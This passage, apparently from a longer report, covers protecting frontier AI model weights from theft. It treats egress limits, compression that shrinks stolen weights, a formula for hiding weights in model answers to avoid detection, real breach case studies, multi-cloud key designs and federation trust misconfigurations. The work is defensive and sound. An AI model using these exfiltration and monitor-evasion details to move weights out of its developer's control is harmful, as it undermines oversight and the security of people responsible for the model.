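The promotion path avoids this because the broker copies from bucket to bucket inside the provider's network, to destinations on a fixed list. The limit then applies to all other transfers, and it can be very low for the training and evaluation accounts, which mostly send out charts, logs and scores. At 1 GB a day per account, a thief would need 2,000 days to get a whole checkpoint out of either one. Interpretability researchers would find this limit tight because a model's intermediate calculations can take up far more space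 than its scores, so they should analyze those calculations inside the evaluation account.

For inference, the limit on outbound data can't be lower than what customers receive. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 blog post, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 TB, so with a limit alone, an attacker could copy out the weights in roughly one day. A commenter on the post estimates 1 to 10 TB of output per data center per day, and weights of 1 to 10 TB. Both are rough guesses from outside the companies, but both imply that a busy service can output as much data in text within days as its model's weights contain.

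### Compression, smaller models and slow theft

A thief can compress the weights and send much less than 2 TB. Brown and colleagues compressed models much further than developers do for their own use, because a thief can repair the damage afterwards with more training. They shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, which they describe as 16-fold compression (from 16 bits it is nearer 14-fold). After further training on about 0.01% as much text as the original training, the model had lost only 1.6% on a standard knowledge test.

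Some researchers consider up to 100-fold compression of the weights achievable. The evidence for that is weaker, since it rests partly on how closely the compressed weights of larger models match the originals. But larger models seemed easier to compress, which would put a lab with a trillion-weight model at greater risk. The thief has to run the compression where the weights are stored, so the lab could notice a large unauthorized job.

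Brown and colleagues also modeled a thief who has taken over a model server and hides pieces of the weights in answers to accounts the thief controls. The theft takes

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

days, where $M$ is the model's size, $c$ the fraction left after compression, $E$ the data each user receives per day, $N$ the number of accounts the thief controls and $s$ the share of each answer that can hide other data. If the defender has a chance $p$ of noticing each day, the thief succeeds with probability $(1-p)^T$.

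Suppose the lab sends its customers 50 GB a day. The thief's accounts receive a tenth of that and can hide data in a tenth of what they receive, so 0.5 GB of weights gets out daily. The last column assumes a 1% chance of detection per day:

| Size after compression | At 10 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | Hidden in answers | Chance that hiding succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB (none) | 27 minutes | 18.5 days | 4,000 days | Practically zero |
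| 125 GB (16-fold) | 100 seconds | 28 hours | 250 days | 8% |
| 20 GB (100-fold) | 16 seconds | 4.4 hours | 40 days | 67% |

A limit of 10 Mbit/s allows 108 GB a day, enough for more than five copies of the model at the highest compression. The lab should base its limits on the compressed size.

Smaller models have the same problem from the start. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each is 16 GB and can be copied out at 10 Mbit/s in under four hours. Fine-tuning sometimes produces only an adapter, a small file of changes to an existing model, and a thief who already has the existing model needs to steal only that file. The lab has to rely on permissions to protect these files. Developers commonly serve large models at half or a quarter of their original size, so these can also be copied out faster than expected.

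Slow theft is harder to judge because the formula assumes the same daily chance of detection at any speed, which gives a slower thief worse odds. A smaller leak is probably harder to notice. If a thief who goes ten times slower is also ten times less likely to be noticed each day, the 250-day theft becomes a 2,500-day theft with the same 8% chance of success. The delay would still help the lab, because few models are worth stealing after nearly seven years. But the same slowdown would turn the 40-day theft into a 400-day one, and the model may well still be valuable by then. Counting the total data that leaves each account over months helps here, because a daily alarm doesn't measure that total.

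Compression can also help the defender. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to predict a larger model's text, so that only what the small model failed to predict needed storing. This reduced the text to about 7% of its size without changing it, and replacing the text with a short rewrite reduced it to 3% to 4%. The lab could compress answers in the inference account and restore them in the customer API account, which would need its own copy of the small model. The 50 GB of daily answers would shrink to 3.5 GB, and the limit could be lowered to match. A thief who took over the entire output would then need 571 days to extract the full checkpoint, or about six days for a 20 GB version.

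One extreme method sends only ten yes-or-no answers from the large model to the small one. This closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones, so customers who pay for the large model would probably notice the remaining difference.

### Anthropic's egress controls since 2025

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025 for the environments that hold its weights. It called them preliminary and, unlike most of its new measures, experimental. Its security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had compromised much of the rest of its systems. Setting the limits also forced its staff to work out how data was leaving its systems, which it said had already improved detection.

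The February 2026 Risk Report makes a more modest claim, that the limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It gives no rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long stealing Anthropic's own models would take. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still lists the limits among ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so the limits may have exceptions that matter.

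In 2025 Anthropic described egress limits as a step toward air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small-scale trial of isolated networks with "green lines" for limited remote connections. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), by October it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity isolation would lose, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. An isolated inference system still has to send answers to customers, so it needs a limit on that one connection. Under draft guidance for SL5, hardware would enforce the limit.

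Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether its production outputs come from a specific set of weights. The prototype's stated purpose is to catch attackers who tamper with a model. This kind of check could also make it harder to smuggle weights out in a model's answers, because a thief has to alter the answers to encode data in them.

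## Breaches that began with an engineer's credentials

Four cases between 2022 and 2026 show how defenses similar to the fictional lab's custodians, key administrators and egress limits fared at real organizations. In each case, an engineer's credentials or a code repository was compromised or left publicly accessible.

None of the four breaches is a known theft of frontier model weights. The losses were password vaults, cryptocurrency, customer records and administrator keys. The cases are also a biased sample, because an organization usually publishes an investigation only after customers, regulators or journalists have noticed the damage, and intrusions that stop at an account boundary are rarely reported. *aws customer security incidents*, a catalog kept by GitHub user ramimac, lists disclosed AWS breaches, including one from 2018 in which a former contractor used a widely shared root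 credential to take data on 40 million users of the education company Chegg. Readers can't calculate how often boundaries fail from such a list, because it leaves out most of the times they worked.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a case in which extortionists had valid AWS credentials for a company. The narrow permissions attached to those credentials limited the damage, but the intruders still opened some files and deleted data.

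### LastPass: one vault with two of the three keys

LastPass sells a password manager, which keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. In 2022 it ran its main service in physical data centers and stored backups of the customer database in AWS buckets. The fullest account of that year's breach is the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), in which the UK's data protection regulator fined the company about £1.2 million. To download a readable copy of the backup database, a person needed three things:

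- an AWS access key
- the storage key that encrypted the backups, which LastPass kept in its source code in encrypted form
- a decryption key for the storage key, which four senior employees kept in their work password vaults

An intruder took over a software developer's company laptop. The developer had already passed the multi-factor check, so the intruder could use that sign-in to enter the development environment. On August 11 the intruder used the hijacked account to try permission-management commands it wasn't authorized to run, which set off an AWS alert. The intruder copied 14 of about 200 code repositories, along with the encrypted storage key.

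At this point the separation between development and backups had worked. LastPass's chief executive, Toubba (2023), wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that the development environment contained no customer data. The storage key was useless without the other two. LastPass rebuilt the environment and replaced the plaintext secrets in the stolen code. It believed the storage key was still safe because the decryption key was kept elsewhere.

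On August 12, the day LastPass opened its formal investigation, an intruder used a known flaw in Plex, a media streaming program, to break into the home computer of one of the four senior employees. A keylogger recorded the engineer's master password, which opened both his personal and work vaults because he had linked them, as was common at LastPass. The intruder got past the multi-factor check with a stolen cookie that marked the computer as trusted. The work vault contained the AWS access key and the decryption key.

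LastPass replaced its AWS access keys between August 16 and 18, but this didn't end the attack because the intruder could still open the engineer's vault. The intruder exported the vault's contents on August 20 and copied the backups from August 19 to September 22. A lab that replaces its keys after a break-in therefore has to make sure the intruder can't read the place where it stores the new ones.

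The first alert about the backups came on October 15, 57 days after the copying began and 23 days after it ended. LastPass's monitoring staff sent a query to a mailing list that included only one LastPass employee. The others worked for GoTo, a company with the same owner, and each side was unsure who should respond. The security team didn't learn of the alert until November 2.

Both the August and October alerts came when an attacker tried to do something unusual for the hijacked identity. The copying used valid permissions, and MakeUseOf quotes LastPass as saying that investigators at first struggled to tell it apart from legitimate work in the shared storage. The lab's alerts on bytes copied therefore have to count permitted reads too.

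The thief got backups of all LastPass customer vaults. In the UK alone, the theft exposed the email addresses of 1,631,410 people and the encrypted vault contents of 1,216,107. GoTo lost encrypted backups and an encryption key from storage it shared with LastPass, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The passwords in the vaults were also encrypted using each customer's master password. The ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read them. Yet TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass* reports that researchers have linked a series of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts to the breach. Weak master passwords could explain this, since a thief with a copy of a vault can keep guessing for years.

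### Safe and Bybit: a short session and several deceived signers

In February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept much of its money in a cold wallet, which was meant to be harder to reach than the funds used for daily trading. Several employees had to sign any transfer out of it, using a web application from another company, Safe{Wallet}.

Attackers reached the signers through a Safe developer. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe's account of the break-in. On February 4, the developer downloaded a software project that was disguised as a stock investment simulator and infected the laptop. The attackers then took over the developer's AWS session. Safe described this developer as one of "the very few personnel" with higher access, so the company had already followed the usual advice to limit such access.

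Safe also limited session length by requiring staff to repeat the multi-factor check every 12 hours to work on its AWS configuration, according to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* describes how the attackers tried and failed to register their own multi-factor device on February 5. They used the developer's live sessions instead, so the 12-hour rule seems only to have inconvenienced them by making them work during the developer's hours.

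The attackers then replaced a JavaScript file in the AWS bucket that supplied Safe's web application. heise online dates the change to February 17, but the forensic report quoted in *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability* (Richardson, 2025) dates it to February 19. The altered application worked normally for everyone until Bybit moved money from its cold wallet. On February 21, Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine internal transfer. According to NCC Group, the transaction gave the attackers control of the wallet.

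Seventeen days after infecting the laptop, the attackers stole about $1.5 billion, and the missing money exposed them. They put a clean file back within two minutes, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

Two outside firms found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. The boundary between the two companies' systems held, but it didn't protect Bybit, because Bybit's signers loaded and trusted whatever Safe's bucket sent them. All the signers also relied on the same application to show them what they were signing, so a tenth signer would have seen the same false page.

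A few days later, Khan (2025), in *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}*, found in Safe's public code repository that the same automated process still uploaded both test and production versions to AWS. Nobody has shown that the attackers used this process, but it suggests that Safe separated development from production less strictly than one would expect from how few developers had privileged access.

### Salesloft Drift: from a code repository to customers' data

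Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, acquired the AI chatbot company Drift in 2024. Drift's customers connect its chatbot to other systems, such as Salesforce, where they keep client records. Each connection depends on an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program use another on a customer's behalf without the customer's password.

Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. The Hacker News (2025), citing Mandiant's investigation, reports that the intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment, took its customers' OAuth tokens and used them to read the customers' data. By the time Salesloft published these findings in September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected.

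CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub. The public findings also don't explain how the intruder got from GitHub into AWS. Khan describes one common way in his study of Safe's repository. A workflow often holds secrets, or can exchange a signed statement from GitHub for a temporary AWS session. Someone who steals a developer's write access to the repository can submit a modified workflow that captures those secrets. If something like this happened at Salesloft, the intruder didn't need an engineer's AWS credentials.

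The boundary between the two parts of the company seems to have held. The intruder explored both application environments, but investigators found only limited reconnaissance on the Salesloft side, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*. This deserves some caution because it is the company's own statement about a lack of evidence, though ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months* reports that Salesloft asked Mandiant to check the separation between the two environments. Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing a boundary that contained an intruder after a break-in.

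It did not help Drift's customers, who had each given Drift standing access to their data. Google's public warning in August came about five months after the first GitHub access. The lab would be in the customers' position if it gave an outside testing company a permanent role in its evaluation account. Capstone Technologies Group's *TruffleHog-Linked Hackers Exploit Trusted AWS Access to Breach Cloud Environments* describes a similar attack in AWS, in which intruders used credentials stolen from the data company Qubole to assume roles in its customers' accounts and download their buckets.

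### CISA: administrator keys in a public repository

In 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a postmortem of a leak of its internal credentials. A contractor had put dozens of them in a public GitHub repository, where they stayed for almost six months. According to Krebs on Security's *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (2026), one file held administrator credentials for three servers on AWS GovCloud, the part of AWS reserved for government work, and another listed plaintext passwords for dozens of internal systems.

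The security company GitGuardian found the repository and, on May 15, asked for help reaching the agency. CISA then needed more than 48 hours to cancel the AWS keys and many of the other secrets, a delay it blamed on the complexity of its systems and their connections to partners. The case is included for its timing, since it is an exposure and not an example of a theft. One of the lab's 2 TB checkpoints could be copied in 48 hours at about 93 megabits per second, or in six months at 1 megabit per second.

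Leaked keys that nobody cancels are common. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* that all 768 keys still gave full control of an account and that 526 belonged to root users.

### The four cases compared

The last four rows of the table are judgments about what would have happened under a different design. Nobody can test them, and those for Salesloft are the weakest because the route into AWS is unknown.

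| | LastPass | Safe and Bybit | Salesloft Drift | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First foothold | Developer's work laptop, then an engineer's home computer | Developer's laptop | Salesloft's GitHub account | Public GitHub repository |
| Credential exposed or taken | AWS access key and decryption key | Live AWS session | Customers' OAuth tokens | AWS administrator keys |
| Time to discovery | 57 days from first copying to first alert | 17 days | About five months | Almost six months |
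| Boundary on the path | Between development and backups | Between Safe and Bybit | Between Salesloft and Drift, and between Drift and its customers | Between three servers |
| Did it hold? | Against the first laptop, but not against the engineer | Yes, but Bybit trusted Safe's application | Apparently between Salesloft and Drift, but not for customers | No known test; one file had keys to all three |
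| Legitimate grant that opened the way | The engineer's access to backups and keys | The developer's access to the live application | Customers' grants to Drift | Administrator rights |
| **Judgment:** finer split | Smaller loss, if each engineer could open only part | Probably, if developers couldn't change live files | Smaller loss, if it divided customers' tokens | Less exposed per key |
| **Judgment:** time-limited access | Probably, if each use needed a new request | No, a 12-hour limit was in place | Partly, if the intruder couldn't renew tokens | Yes, for the AWS keys |
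| **Judgment:** separate key custody | Probably, since the thief would need a second victim | No, the altered file wasn't secret | Unclear | Little effect |
| **Judgment:** second approver | Probably, if storage enforced it | Yes at Safe, but not with Bybit's method | Perhaps, for changes to workflows | Probably, if administrator actions needed one |

#### Fewer people or more accounts

More accounts would have done little to protect LastPass if the same four engineers could enter all of them. Dividing the backups among the engineers would have cut the loss from one hijacking to about a quarter, but only one person could then have restored each part. At Safe, the useful split would have kept every developer's session out of the live application and let only a release program change it.

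This fits the earlier count of researcher-checkpoint pairs. The boundary around LastPass's backups stopped an intruder with a developer's access but not one with the access of someone on the list. That list had only four people, fewer than the ten custodians at the fictional lab. A short list gives attackers fewer targets but also makes it clearer whom to target, and Toubba says that information from the first incident helped the intruder pick targets for the second. The lab should probably keep the custodians' names out of the documents and code that 120 researchers can read.

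#### When expiry works

Short-lived credentials would have helped most at CISA, where a key that expired after an hour would have been useless to almost anyone who found it later. They would have helped least at Safe, because the attackers had access to the developer's machine and got a new session whenever the developer signed in.

Even the shortest AWS role session, 15 minutes, can be long enough for a fast attacker. In a November 2025 intrusion described by Sysdig, a cloud security company, attackers using AI went from stolen AWS credentials to administrator rights in under 10 minutes. They inserted code into a function that, much like the researcher's build job in the earlier chain of three grants, ran with more permissions than they had. They moved through 19 principals in all.

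Granting access only for a named task would have hindered the Safe attackers. The developer could have stayed signed in all day without the right to change the live file. An attacker controlling the laptop would have had to request that right and persuade someone else to approve it, or wait for a real release.

#### Separate places are not separate custodians

LastPass stored its keys in different places but did not divide them among different people. One was in the source code and the decryption key was in the vaults, so the company believed the first theft was harmless. But the engineer's vault held two of the three keys, and the first intruder had already copied the code containing the third.

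The ICO focused on the engineer's computer. It concluded that allowing work vaults only on company devices would have greatly reduced the risk but not removed it, since the first victim was using a company laptop. Separate passwords for the two vaults would have made the intruder wait, undetected, until the engineer typed the second one. Both criticisms are reasonable, but these measures would only have made it harder to gain the engineer's access. If a different person had held the decryption key, that access wouldn't have been enough.

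The lab's plan meets this standard for its people, because the ten custodians can't decrypt and the three key administrators can't open files, but it doesn't meet it for its programs. The evaluation role can both read and decrypt a checkpoint, so an engineer who can take on that role is in the same position as the LastPass engineer. The lab should reserve the role for jobs and prevent anyone from using it in a personal session.

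LastPass also used a storage key that it had to supply to AWS, so anyone with a copy could use it. If the master key had stayed inside AWS's key service, nobody could have copied it from the vault, and LastPass could have blocked its use by changing one policy. The access key in the same vault might still have had permission to call that service, so different people have to control the access key and the key service.

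#### What the approver sees

The theft from Bybit is the clearest example of how two-party control can fail. The lab's approvers sign a short statement with a hardware key before the broker moves a checkpoint. If they read that statement on a web page that an attacker can alter, the page could show the evaluation account as the destination while the text they sign names another. Approvers should therefore read the statement on a separate device with its own software. A hardware key without a screen can't display the statement.

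If an approver is deceived anyway, the broker's fixed list of destinations limits the damage. The approver could send a checkpoint only to another of the lab's own accounts, and the attacker would still need a way to get it out. Bybit's signers had no comparable limit, and one mistaken approval gave away the whole wallet. Edits to the lab's list need the same two-party control, on the same separate devices, or the attacker will start by changing the list.

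For code changes, the second approver has to review workflows as well as programs. Otherwise, someone could add a workflow to the model pipeline's repository and run it before anyone has reviewed it. The lab can write its release role's trust policy to accept only a signed statement from one named workflow in the reviewed version of the code.

### How much an egress limit allows before discovery

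The time to discovery also affects how well the lab's egress limit of 1 GB a day for its training and evaluation accounts protects the weights. At that rate, a full checkpoint would take years to copy out, but the two compressed versions, at 125 GB and 20 GB, would take 125 days and 20 days.

An intruder sending out 1 GB a day would have 17 GB after 17 days, the time between the infection of the Safe developer's laptop and the theft. That is just short of the smaller, 20 GB file. The 57 days it took LastPass to receive an alert would be more than enough for that file, and five months, as at Salesloft, would be enough for the 125 GB version.

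These are worst cases, since the intruder would have to start at once, run the compression inside the lab unnoticed and use the whole allowance every day. Still, to stop the 20 GB file from leaving within six months, the lab would have to lower the limit to about 110 MB a day. That is probably enough for scores and charts, but not for detailed training logs. The lab could instead keep a running 90-day total for each account and have a person investigate any that passes 10 GB. This would disrupt work less and would catch a steady leak of 1 GB a day after ten days.

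## Spreading one lab across several cloud providers

The fictional lab's broker copies checkpoints between buckets inside one provider's network. Large AI developers can't always do this, because they buy computing power wherever they can get it and sell their models through several providers.

### Who uses which cloud

According to an inventory Anthropic published in February 2026, the company offered its main commercial models directly and through all three large cloud providers, on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Azure. Versions for national security work ran in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds. The inventory lists where customers and staff use the models, but not where Anthropic trains them. Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, writes that Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs.

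OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft on February 27 that Azure was the only cloud provider for its "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory between requests. This included stateless calls that came from OpenAI's partnership with Amazon. Azure also hosted OpenAI's own products. OpenAI could still commit to computing power elsewhere, for example through Stargate, its data center project. Contracts like these can change within months, so these terms may be out of date.

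Google runs its own cloud, so for its Gemini models the developer and the provider are the same company.

### Renting machines is different from selling through a platform

When a lab rents training capacity, the checkpoints stay in accounts that the lab controls. The lab's own bucket policies, key policies and egress limits apply, whichever provider owns the machines.

When a provider sells the lab's model on its own platform, the weights may sit in accounts that the provider controls. The lab decides which checkpoint to deliver, but then depends on its contract and the provider's security to protect the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covered this case by requiring documentation of how models meet its security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

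A lab therefore needs separate approval rules for the two arrangements. A provider that only sells finished models has no need for unreleased checkpoints.

### Three designs for the fictional lab

Suppose the lab starts using AWS, Google Cloud and Azure together. It has 30 checkpoints. Six are being tested at any time, and three others, one per model family, are available to paying customers. Each provider needs four people who can change permissions, and each key system needs three administrators.

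A lab can assign each function to a single provider. For example, it might train models and store checkpoints on AWS, evaluate the models on Google Cloud and serve customers from Azure. This design is easy to understand, but the lab can't sell through AWS or Google Cloud, or move a training run to another provider that has idle chips.

The lab builds its whole account tree on each of the three providers and keeps all 30 checkpoints on every one, so any team can work on any provider.

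The lab keeps the master copies of all 30 checkpoints on AWS. It copies a checkpoint to the other two providers only for a test or a deployment, and deletes the copy afterwards. The lab encrypts the copies itself, and programs on all three clouds request the data keys from the key service on AWS.

The table leaves out backups and the checkpoints of training runs in progress. It counts one cross-cloud grant for each direction in which one provider's accounts trust programs on another. The third design splits the six checkpoints under test evenly between Google Cloud and Azure.

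| | One provider per function | Same layout on each | One home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copies | 39 | 105 | 45 |
| Administrators | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Key systems | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cross-cloud grants | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Different checkpoints exposed if one provider fails | 30 on AWS, 6 on Google Cloud, 3 on Azure | 30 on any of them | 30 on AWS, 6 on either of the others |

The lab could reduce the number of administrators by having the same people run all three clouds, but then an attacker who compromised one administrator would gain access to all three.

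The repeated layout looks much better if each model family has its own home provider. The lab then has 45 stored copies instead of 105, and a failure at one provider exposes 12 checkpoints: the 10 from the family based there and one released model from each of the other two families. The lab still needs all six grants to deliver released models from each provider to the other two.

For most labs that sell through several platforms, one home for the keys is probably the best choice. Its main weakness is that an outage of the key service on AWS stops programs on all three clouds from loading a model. A provider may also refuse to sell a model that depends on another company's key service, in which case the lab would need a second key system for that copy.

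All three designs weaken the egress limit, because the lab must allow at least one fast route out of AWS's network to copy a checkpoint to Google Cloud. A network rule that lets the broker reach Google's storage service may also let it reach an attacker's bucket there, and AWS's policies can't distinguish between the two destinations. The lab should therefore encrypt each checkpoint before it leaves, so that an intruder who redirects the copy can't read it without permission to use the key.

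### How a program on one cloud signs in to another

Workload identity federation lets a program on one cloud sign in to another without a long-lived key. It works much like single sign-on for staff, except that a program presents the signed statement of identity.

Suppose an evaluation program on Google Cloud needs a role on AWS. It runs under Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a cluster of machines and groups them into namespaces. The exchange goes like this:

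1. An AWS administrator registers the cluster as a trusted **issuer**, meaning a party that signs tokens. The issuer has a web address where it publishes the public keys for checking its signatures.
2. The program gets a **token** from the cluster. The token names the issuer, the intended recipient (called the audience), an expiry time and the **subject**, which is the identity of the program. Here the subject is `system:serviceaccount:evaluation:checkpoint-loader`.
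3. The program sends the token to AWS and names the role it wants.
4. AWS checks the signature and expiry time, then compares the audience and subject with the conditions in the role's trust policy. If they match, it returns temporary credentials.

The subject condition largely determines which programs can take on the role. Suppose the administrator writes `system:serviceaccount:evaluation:*` to avoid editing the policy for every new program. Later, an engineer installs a notebook server in the same namespace so that researchers can plot test scores. Its subject is `system:serviceaccount:evaluation:notebook`, which matches the condition. Anyone who can run code in the notebook can now take on the role and load checkpoints, although nobody has changed anything on AWS.

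Naming the exact subject fixes this only if the lab also controls who can start programs in the namespace, because anyone who can start a program there can usually run it as `checkpoint-loader`.

Omitting the subject condition can be much worse. Google signs identity tokens for all its customers' service accounts under one issuer, and the program requesting a token chooses the audience. If a trust policy checks only the issuer and audience, anyone with a Google Cloud account can request a matching token and assume the role. They need to know only the role's name and the audience, neither of which is secret.

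Anthropic rejects requests to operate on sensitive resources if the requests come from outside approved network locations, so that stolen credentials don't work on an attacker's machines. A lab with programs on three clouds has to approve addresses on all three. It should approve only addresses reserved for its own use, because an attacker can rent a machine from the same provider.

Even with a perfect policy, the AWS role is only as safe as the Google Cloud cluster that issues the tokens. Anyone who takes over the cluster's signing key can create a token for any subject.

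### Does the weakest provider set the level of security?

Jang argues that a model's weights get only as much protection as the weakest chip or data center that handles them. If several providers hold the same model, the result is actually slightly worse than that. Suppose two providers each have a 1% chance per year of a failure that exposes everything the lab keeps there, and a third has a 3% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing the model is

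$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.97 \approx 4.9\%$$

a year, compared with 3% for the weakest provider alone and 1% for either of the others.

Some evidence suggests that providers differ this much, though nobody has published failure rates. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company expects its weights to become harder to protect as new computing capacity comes online at providers of uneven security maturity. Chips differ too. A Google representative told a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the chip itself, while NVIDIA's newer GPUs did. Jang points out that a lab can restrict its most sensitive weights to chips with this protection, but that doing so gets harder as the lab adds more kinds of hardware.

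The usual argument for using several providers is that it protects a lab from the failure of any one. For example, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra let an attacker act as an administrator of almost any customer's directory, but it would not have given that attacker access to an AWS account that held model weights and used another company's identity provider.

This reply is correct if the providers hold different models, or if a thief has to break into two providers. With one model family per provider, the chance that some provider fails is still 4.9% a year, but one failure no longer exposes all 30 checkpoints. If the encrypted checkpoints are on a provider with a 1% risk and the keys are on the one with a 3% risk, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.03%. But splitting them this way protects only stored files, because once a server loads a model, the provider running the server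 has the decrypted weights in memory.

So spreading across providers can protect the lab's unreleased checkpoints, but not the three models it sells everywhere. The weakest-provider argument holds for those models. A lab may still accept the risk to reach more customers, or to keep one provider's outage from stopping its whole business.

### Are the provider's own staff attackers?

Cloud providers enforce the account boundary, so it offers little protection against a provider that decides to get around it. In November 2025 Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong that this probably put Anthropic in violation of its own security policy. The argument has four steps:

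1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against most attackers, and explicitly included corporate espionage teams.
2. Claude is available in many cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by changing access logs.
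4. A competent team with that access could read the weights from a running server.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he cared more about whether the policy was meant as written.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named. ASL-3 is the level of safeguards Anthropic requires for its more capable models. Clinton couldn't discuss particular partnerships. His reply addresses a suspicion that Anthropic had quietly relaxed its rules for partners, but not the claim that the rules can't stop a provider's executives. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a policy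 change of May 14, 2025 addressed the concern.

That change excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. According to Anthropic (2026), the policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The dispute was then about who counts as an insider. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, took the word to cover people outside the company who have authorized access, and said Habryka's scenario was out of scope. Habryka and several people Habryka had consulted took it to mean Anthropic's own staff.

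Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", which causes it trouble whether read broadly or narrowly. Habryka estimated that if this includes everyone at a provider who can get to those machines, the exception covers 2,000 to 3,000 people, not the 50 to 100 that readers would expect. Karnofsky said the intended meaning was people with authorized access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at partners had it. But under that meaning, an executive without such authorization isn't an insider, and the exception no longer excludes Habryka's espionage team.

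Habryka's reading of the text is better, because Anthropic attached its definition of insiders to the words "internal employees" in its list of attackers. Another commenter pointed out that a broad exception also weakens the promise to defend against ordinary criminals, who typically break in by hacking an insider and using that person's access.

Anthropic has a stronger case that the actual danger is small. Karnofsky was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups, and a theft ordered by a cloud executive would add little to that risk. It would also be a serious crime against a customer. It is less clear whether such a theft would work. One commenter cited AWS's claim that its Nitro System gives staff no way to reach customer data, and an outside review by NCC Group that found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long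 record of defeating such protections. Both can be right, because Nitro can block an administrator's commands without stopping someone who attaches a probe to an accelerator.

Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording. The February 2026 risk report kept the phrase about systems that process weights and still listed corporate espionage as in scope. That month, Anthropic (2026) rewrote the whole policy, separating what it would do alone from what it recommended for the industry. It argued that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest protections without collective action.

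Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, keeps the company's own commitment at ASL-3 or better. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that all developers guard against insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive. It also says that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If such a regime existed and covered Google and Microsoft, a lab under it would not need to treat either company as a threat.

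The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that Anthropic still had only ASL-3 security although it had an internal model more capable than any it sold. A lab with such a model can at least keep it off other companies' sales platforms. If the lab rents training machines from a provider that also builds competing models, it can train its best model elsewhere or insist on hardware that prevents the provider's staff from accessing the machines' memory.

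## Proving that accounts are isolated with policy reasoning tools

The fictional lab relies on bucket policies, key policies and trust policies in more than a dozen accounts, and one careless line in any of them can give the wrong person a way to reach the weights. Sending test requests and checking that the cloud refuses them can't cover every case, because a request can contain any user name, file name and network address. A policy reasoning tool instead turns a policy into a logical formula and proves which requests the policy can allow. This proof can rule out access granted by mistake, but it can't rule out that someone will misuse access the lab meant to grant.

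### How a policy becomes a formula

In 2018 Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described Zelkova, the tool that AWS built for this purpose. Every AWS request has a principal $p$, an action $a$ and a resource $r$, along with details such as the network address. Each statement in a policy allows or denies some of these requests. Zelkova represents a statement as

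$$S = (p \text{ matches}) \land (a \text{ matches}) \land (r \text{ matches}) \land (\text{all conditions hold})$$

and combines the allow statements $A_1, A_2, \dots$ and deny statements $D_1, D_2, \dots$ into one formula for the whole policy:

$$P = (A_1 \lor A_2 \lor \dots) \land \neg(D_1 \lor D_2 \lor \dots)$$

Here $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". The policy allows a request if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does.

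Zelkova passes the formula to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The solver can reason about text patterns, numbers and network addresses, so a single step can rule out infinitely many requests.

The lab writes its rule as a second policy, $B$, which allows every request the lab would accept. The first policy, $P$, obeys the rule if $B$ allows every request that $P$ allows. To check this, the solver looks for a request that $P$ allows and $B$ does not ($P \land \neg B$). It either finds such a request, which shows that $P$ breaks the rule, or proves that none exists.

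### Can an outsider read the weights bucket?

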